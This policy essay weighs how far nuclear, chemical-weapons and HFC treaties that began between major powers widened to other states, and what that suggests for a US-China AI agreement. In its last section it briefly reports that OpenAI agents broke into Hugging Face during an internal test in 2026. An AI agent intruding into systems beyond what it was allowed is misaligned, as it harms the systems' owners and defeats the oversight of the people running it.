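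France and China refused to sign the treaty. The encyclopedia entry *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* attributes this to their unwillingness to accept continued nuclear domination by the other three nuclear powers. So the treaty did not bind the two countries it would have constrained most, including China, which was about to test its first bomb. France stopped testing in the atmosphere in 1974 and China in 1980, but neither has joined the treaty.

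The original parties to the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty accepted the same ban as everyone else, although it was less of a burden for them. Kennedy told the Senate that the United States had more experience of underground testing than any other nation, and that other powers could develop weapons more cheaply and quickly by testing in the atmosphere. The United States and the Soviet Union continued testing underground for about three decades. India tested its first nuclear device underground in 1974, which the treaty allowed.

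The three original parties also kept control of the text, because an amendment needs a majority that includes all of them. In August 1988, according to Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*, Mexico, Indonesia and four other countries proposed extending the ban to underground tests. Enough parties supported them to force a conference, which met in January 1991, but the United States and Britain opposed the change, and either could have blocked it.

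In 1996 governments negotiated a separate comprehensive ban that takes effect only when 44 named states have ratified it, which gave many more countries a veto. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reported that Tonga had become the 179th country to ratify, but that nine of the 44 still had not. They include the United States and China, which have signed but not ratified, and Russia, which revoked its ratification in 2023. The comprehensive ban is therefore still not in force, although it has far more parties than the 1963 treaty.

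The 1963 test ban deal between the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union probably caused the wider treaty. The United States and Britain had put a similar draft to a committee of 18 nations in 1962, but the committee had made no progress. After the three governments wrote a text together in 1963, other states joined it within weeks.

### A pledge that helped to restart stalled talks

China took part in only one of the deals that expanded to more countries, and it covered hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) rather than weapons. These gases, used in refrigerators and air conditioners, replaced chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. From 2009, Micronesia, the United States and others proposed phasing them down through the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on the ozone layer, which every UN member had joined. China and India were among the countries that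 resisted formal negotiations.

In June 2013 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed to "work together and with other countries" to phase down hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), using the Montreal Protocol's expertise and institutions. The White House estimated that a global phase-down could avoid the equivalent of about 90 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2050 (*United States and China Agree to Work Together on Phase Down of HFCs*, 2013). *China's Shifting Stance on Hydrofluorocarbons* (Hart 2013) treated the pledge as a change in Beijing's position. Three months later the two presidents agreed to set up a contact group under the protocol to discuss issues including financial and technology support and an amendment (The White House, *United States and China Reach Agreement on Phase Down of HFCs*).

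Achim Steiner, head of the UN Environment Programme, said in 2013 that the signal from the two countries would matter "if it paves the way to a universal agreement", UNEP reported. India and several Gulf states still had doubts, and formal negotiations began only in November 2015. Almost 200 nations agreed on the phase-down in Kigali, Rwanda, in October 2016, Cooling Post reported.

Liberia became the 100th country to ratify the Kigali Amendment in July 2020, before either China or the United States, the two governments that had made the pledge. China ratified in 2021 and the United States in 2022. UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVII/17* (2025) records 169 parties as of November 2025, and Madagascar became the 174th in August 2026. The other 24 of the Montreal Protocol's 198 parties have not joined.

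Poorer countries had good reasons to join. The protocol's fund, paid for by rich countries, covers much of the cost of switching to other gases, and the amendment gives developing countries more time. Madagascar, for example, must cut HFC consumption by 80% by 2045 (International Institute of Refrigeration, *Madagascar joins global effort against climate change as 174th country*, 2026), while rich countries must cut theirs by 85% by 2036. Parties will also have to stop trading HFCs with non-parties in 2033.

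China is on the same schedule as Madagascar, not the United States, so even the two countries that made the 2013 pledge accepted different duties. Few governments would put China in the same group as Madagascar for AI.

The 2013 pledge plausibly contributed to the amendment, because the Montreal Protocol's members work by consensus and could not have amended it over China's opposition. But the treaty, the fund and several draft amendments already existed. The two presidents removed one obstacle from a process that included all the treaty's members, and negotiators still had to win India's agreement separately.

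### Two deals made inside wider talks

The UN General Assembly called for a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1965, almost two years before Washington and Moscow had a joint text. It gave the task to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee, which included both nuclear and non-nuclear states. According to the committee's minutes, the delegate of the United Arab Republic, as Egypt was then called, welcomed the resolution as the start of the last stage of the work.

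The committee could not finish without its two co-chairs, the United States and the Soviet Union. They disagreed mainly about NATO, because Moscow wanted to ensure that West Germany would never share control of a nuclear weapon. PIR Center's *Negotiations on Articles I II of the NPT* (2025), a Russian study, concludes that the two powers settled the treaty's first two articles between themselves. These articles forbid nuclear-armed states from transferring nuclear weapons and other states from acquiring them. According to PIR Center, Washington was in effect negotiating with Moscow and its own allies at the same time, so the allies had some influence over a text they did not write.

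On 24 August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union, co-chairs of the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee, submitted matching drafts of a treaty to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. In *Statement by the President on the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee's Draft Treaty*, Johnson (1967) said the issue was "not whether some have nuclear weapons while others do not", but whether nations would stop the situation from getting worse.

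Countries without nuclear weapons wanted more than that. The Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee recorded that autumn that, according to the United Arab Republic's delegate, the drafts would let a non-nuclear state join the treaty and still help another non-nuclear state outside it build a bomb. The committee never explicitly closed that gap, but it got other changes. The revised text of January 1968 contained an article on disarmament, which the first drafts had mentioned only in the preamble. It also required the members to decide after 25 years whether to continue the treaty, and in 1995 they extended it indefinitely.

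More than 50 countries signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) alongside the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union on 1 July 1968. It entered into force in 1970 and now has 190 parties, or 191 counting North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003. France and China, which are nuclear-weapon states under the treaty, joined only in 1992. India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan have never signed.

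The NPT's members accept openly unequal duties. Five states may keep nuclear weapons for now and promise to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. The others give up such weapons for good and admit international inspectors. They joined partly to get help with civilian nuclear power, but a country without the bomb also gains a lot if its neighbours promise not to acquire it. The National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008) notes that American intelligence had warned of as many as 15 countries with incentives to develop nuclear weapons, and that five countries did so after the treaty opened for signature. As the archive says, it is debatable how much credit the treaty deserves for the lower number.

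The sequence for chemical weapons was similar but longer. A UN committee began work on a ban in March 1980, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and the United States and the Soviet Union resumed bilateral talks alongside it in June 1984. In June 1990 George Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed an accord to stop making chemical weapons and destroy most of their stocks. The accord's full title, given in the Federation of American Scientists' *CWC timeline*, included "Measures to Facilitate" the multilateral convention. The American delegation sent the text to the Geneva negotiators on 12 June, according to the United Nations' *Letter dated 90/06/12 from the Acting Representative of the United States* (1990).

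The accord required each country to cut its chemical weapons stock to 5,000 tonnes by 2002. SIPRI's *The Destruction of Chemical Weapons and Chemical Warfare Agents* presents the accord as a signal to the other negotiators that it was time to finish a global convention.

The 1990 accord could also have undermined the convention, because it would have let each power keep 500 tonnes until other states capable of making chemical weapons had joined. Many governments thought this repeated the NPT's approach of setting different rules for powerful states. Bush dropped the demand in May 1991. The finished convention requires every party to destroy all its chemical weapons, although Russia did not finish until 2017 and the United States until 2023.

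ADST, an oral-history archive of American diplomacy, reports that 130 states signed the Chemical Weapons Convention within two days in January 1993, and that it entered into force in April 1997 with 87 parties. By 2018 it had 193 parties. Egypt, Israel and North Korea were among the few states that had not joined. Members can get help if someone attacks them with chemical weapons. Since 2000 they have not been allowed to trade certain chemicals with non-members, so a country with a chemical industry loses some trade by staying out.

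The bilateral accord never entered into force, because the convention superseded it. The accord seems to have mattered mainly by helping the negotiators in Geneva, though they had already been working for a decade and the end of the Cold War was making many agreements easier to reach.

### Limits that stayed between two countries

Washington and Moscow limited their long-range nuclear weapons in a series of agreements from 1972 onwards. Only three other countries ever took part. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had Soviet missiles on their territory when the Soviet Union broke up, and in 1992 they agreed to give them up. The last treaty in the series, New START, capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. It expired in February 2026, leaving the two countries without such a limit for the first time in decades, according to *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026).

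For most of that time, the limits didn't need to cover other countries, because the two powers had so many more warheads than anyone else that they could cut deeply and still be far ahead. By the 2020s China was building up its arsenal quickly, and Trump wanted it in the next treaty. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reports that he turned down Vladimir Putin's offer to keep to New START's central limits in the meantime, and that no negotiations have followed with Russia or China.

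Trump and Xi met Putin for 80 minutes in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the same day they discussed AI there. The three presidents declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and promised to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date for it. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported that Putin acknowledged nobody would be forced to comply. The Arms Control Association pointed out that the three countries had already been holding a dialogue of this kind with Britain and France since 2010, without tangible results on disarmament.

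China rejects three-way cuts because its arsenal is much smaller. In early 2025 it had roughly 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia each had more than 5,000, including retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. If all three cut by the same percentage, China would stay behind permanently. An equal ceiling would either let China build far more weapons than it has or require deep American and Russian cuts. It is hard to find a formula that all three would prefer to having no treaty.

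The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty is a better test, because its members did try to widen it. The United States and the Soviet Union gave up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. They scrapped 2,692 of them, according to Oneindia (2007), and each side's inspectors watched the other side do it.

Twenty years after Washington and Moscow signed their treaty to eliminate intermediate-range missiles, the United Nations' *Joint United States-Russian Statement on the Treaty on the Elimination of Intermediate-Range* (2007) called on interested states to discuss "imparting a global character to this important regime". The two governments noted that the treaty had no end date but restrained only a few states, while more and more countries acquired such missiles. In the debate recorded in the United Nations' *Number of Missiles Relevant to Treaty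 Grows 'Quantitatively and Qualitatively'* (2007), the American representative said that other states had also owned such missiles during the Cold War, but that few people had paid attention.

Russia circulated an outline of a wider INF treaty in 2008, but no negotiations followed. China, India, Pakistan, Iran and others relied on the ground-launched missiles it would have banned. The United States and Russia could do without them because they had longer-range missiles and missiles on ships and aircraft. They also offered the other countries nothing in return for giving theirs up. Russia may not have expected much from the proposal. Crook notes in *United States and Russia reaffirm support for INF treaty* that Russian officials had been threatening to leave the treaty.

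From 2014 the United States accused Russia of breaking the INF Treaty with a new cruise missile, which Russia denied. In 2017 Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, told Congress that about 95% of China's land-based missile force would violate the treaty if China belonged to it. The United States gave notice in February 2019 that it would withdraw, citing Russia's violations and also complaining about China's missiles, and the treaty ended that August. China's absence from the treaty gave the United States another reason to leave, though it did not end the agreement by itself.

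### What the agreements that widened have in common

The Parties column counts states that have ratified or otherwise joined, except where it gives an earlier date.

| | Who negotiated | Parties | What drew others in | Who stayed out | Same duties for the leading powers? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain | 125 UN members by 2018 | Less fallout, at almost no cost | France and China | Yes, but they can veto amendments |
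| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | An 18-nation committee, with US and Soviet drafts | 190, without North Korea | Neighbours' restraint; civilian nuclear technology | India, Israel, Pakistan, South Sudan | No |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | The Conference on Disarmament, helped by the 1990 accord | 193 by 2018 | Help if attacked; trade in chemicals | Egypt, Israel and North Korea, among others | Yes |
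| Kigali Amendment, 2016 | The Montreal Protocol's members, after the 2013 pledge | 174 | Money and longer deadlines | 24 members of the protocol | No; China has longer than the United States |
| Strategic arms limits, 1972–2026 | The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia | Two; briefly five | Nothing | Every other nuclear power | Broadly equal between the two |
| INF Treaty, 1987–2019 | The United States and the Soviet Union | The two and Soviet successor states | Nothing | China, India and others with such missiles | Yes, between the two |

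Each agreement that expanded to other states gave them a text they could join. Three were open from the start, and the Kigali Amendment used a treaty that every state already belonged to. In 2007, any government that wanted to join the INF Treaty had nothing to sign. A text that other states can join is plainly necessary, but it isn't enough. The comprehensive test ban has one, and 30 years later it is still not in force because it requires ratification by the countries least willing to ratify.

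Weaker states also had reasons to join. The test ban gave them cleaner air and required almost nothing of them, while the Kigali Amendment offered them money. A country that could have built a bomb gave up much more by joining the NPT, but it gained some confidence that its rivals would not build one either.

Equal duties helped with chemical weapons, where governments would probably have resented another two-tier treaty, but they were not essential to making an agreement global. Almost every state has joined the NPT, the most unequal of the four, though India has cited that inequality as a reason to stay out. The Kigali Amendment is also unequal, but its stricter duties fall on developed countries. States seem willing to accept different duties if the difference benefits them, or if they would be worse off with no agreement.

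In all four cases, the leading powers wanted other countries to join because countries outside the agreement could have undermined it by putting fallout into the air, building nuclear bombs, using poison gas or producing HFCs. By contrast, American and Soviet leaders could limit their intercontinental missiles without countries such as Brazil, which had none. By the time they began to worry about other countries' missiles, they had already agreed on terms that suited only the two of them.

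Membership figures overstate how complete all four agreements are. States that stayed out usually wanted what the agreement restricted, as France and China did in 1963. Coverage, meaning the share of states engaged in the restricted activity that joined, is therefore a better measure. More than 100 states signed the test ban, but only four had tested a nuclear weapon by then, and one of them, France, refused to sign.

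### How much six cases can prove

Four of the six agreements widened, but this is almost no evidence of how often such agreements do, because the six are well known and were picked to include both outcomes. Washington and Moscow also prepared the drafts that became the treaties on outer space (1967), weapons on the seabed (1971) and biological weapons (1972), all of which other states joined. They made six other agreements that stayed bilateral, on the hotline (1963), nuclear accidents (1971), incidents at sea (1972), preventing nuclear war (1973), notice of missile launches (1988) and dangerous military activities (1989). With these nine included, seven of 15 agreements widened, or just under half. Counting each strategic arms treaty separately would lower the share further.

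The cases are not independent, because most involve the United States and the Soviet Union within a 30-year period, and success in one may have led to the next. Kennedy called the test ban an "opening wedge" against the spread of nuclear weapons, and the NPT followed five years later. Only the HFC pledge was between the United States and China, and it was made when relations were better than they are now.

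Wide membership is also little evidence that members comply. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 ban on biological weapons, which has no inspectors, and secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. An AI agreement could likewise fail even with nearly 200 members.

### How far the comparison carries over to AI

The US-China incident channel is much more like the 1963 hotline than the test ban. The hotline never became a global treaty. France set up its own link with Moscow in 1966, and Britain did so in 1967. The agreement on incidents at sea spread the same way. Britain signed a version with the Soviet Union in 1986, and other NATO members followed. If AI follows this pattern, India and Pakistan would copy the channel and no other country would join the original. Copies would suit pairs of nuclear-armed rivals, but they would do little for a country like Australia, which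 needs a warning from whichever country the accident starts in.

The test ban is a more useful precedent for a US-China agreement to restrict AI models. In 1963 the negotiators banned the explosions they could detect from abroad and gave up on banning underground tests. Outsiders can see when a company releases a model but can't easily see what it trains or uses internally. Washington and Beijing could therefore start by restricting releases, and other states could join without admitting inspectors. But companies could go on building dangerous systems in private, much as the two superpowers went on testing underground. An agreement limited to releases would not cover internal tests like the one in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

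A deeper agreement would be harder to verify than the INF missile treaty was. Inspectors counted the missiles as they were destroyed. Chips and large data centres can be counted in a similar way, but a model is a file, so unlike a missile it can be copied to a foreign server while the original stays in place. HFCs are also easier to track than models because they pass through customs in cylinders.

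Private companies build most advanced AI, and the chemical weapons negotiators also had to deal with private industry. In February 1989 the United States held a trial inspection at a private chemical plant to find out whether inspectors could work there without disrupting the business, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Inspectors now visit civilian plants in many countries. But an AI company would be accepting limits on its most valuable product, whereas chemical companies earned almost nothing from nerve gas, and some makers of HFCs already had substitutes to sell.

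Under the NPT, countries agreed to forgo nuclear weapons in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. A similar bargain looks attractive for AI because many governments want better models and more chips. But civilian technology can be diverted to weapons. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. A capable AI model would be even harder to confine to civilian use than a reactor.

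Time is probably the biggest difference. The Kigali Amendment came about three years and four months after the HFC pledge, which is quick for a global agreement. At the sixfold yearly improvement that Ho and colleagues estimated, the computing power needed to reach a given AI capability would fall about 400-fold in that time. China was outside the test ban in 1963 and tested its first bomb 14 months later. If a US-China AI agreement took as long as Kigali to bring in other countries, several new developers could similarly emerge outside it at once.
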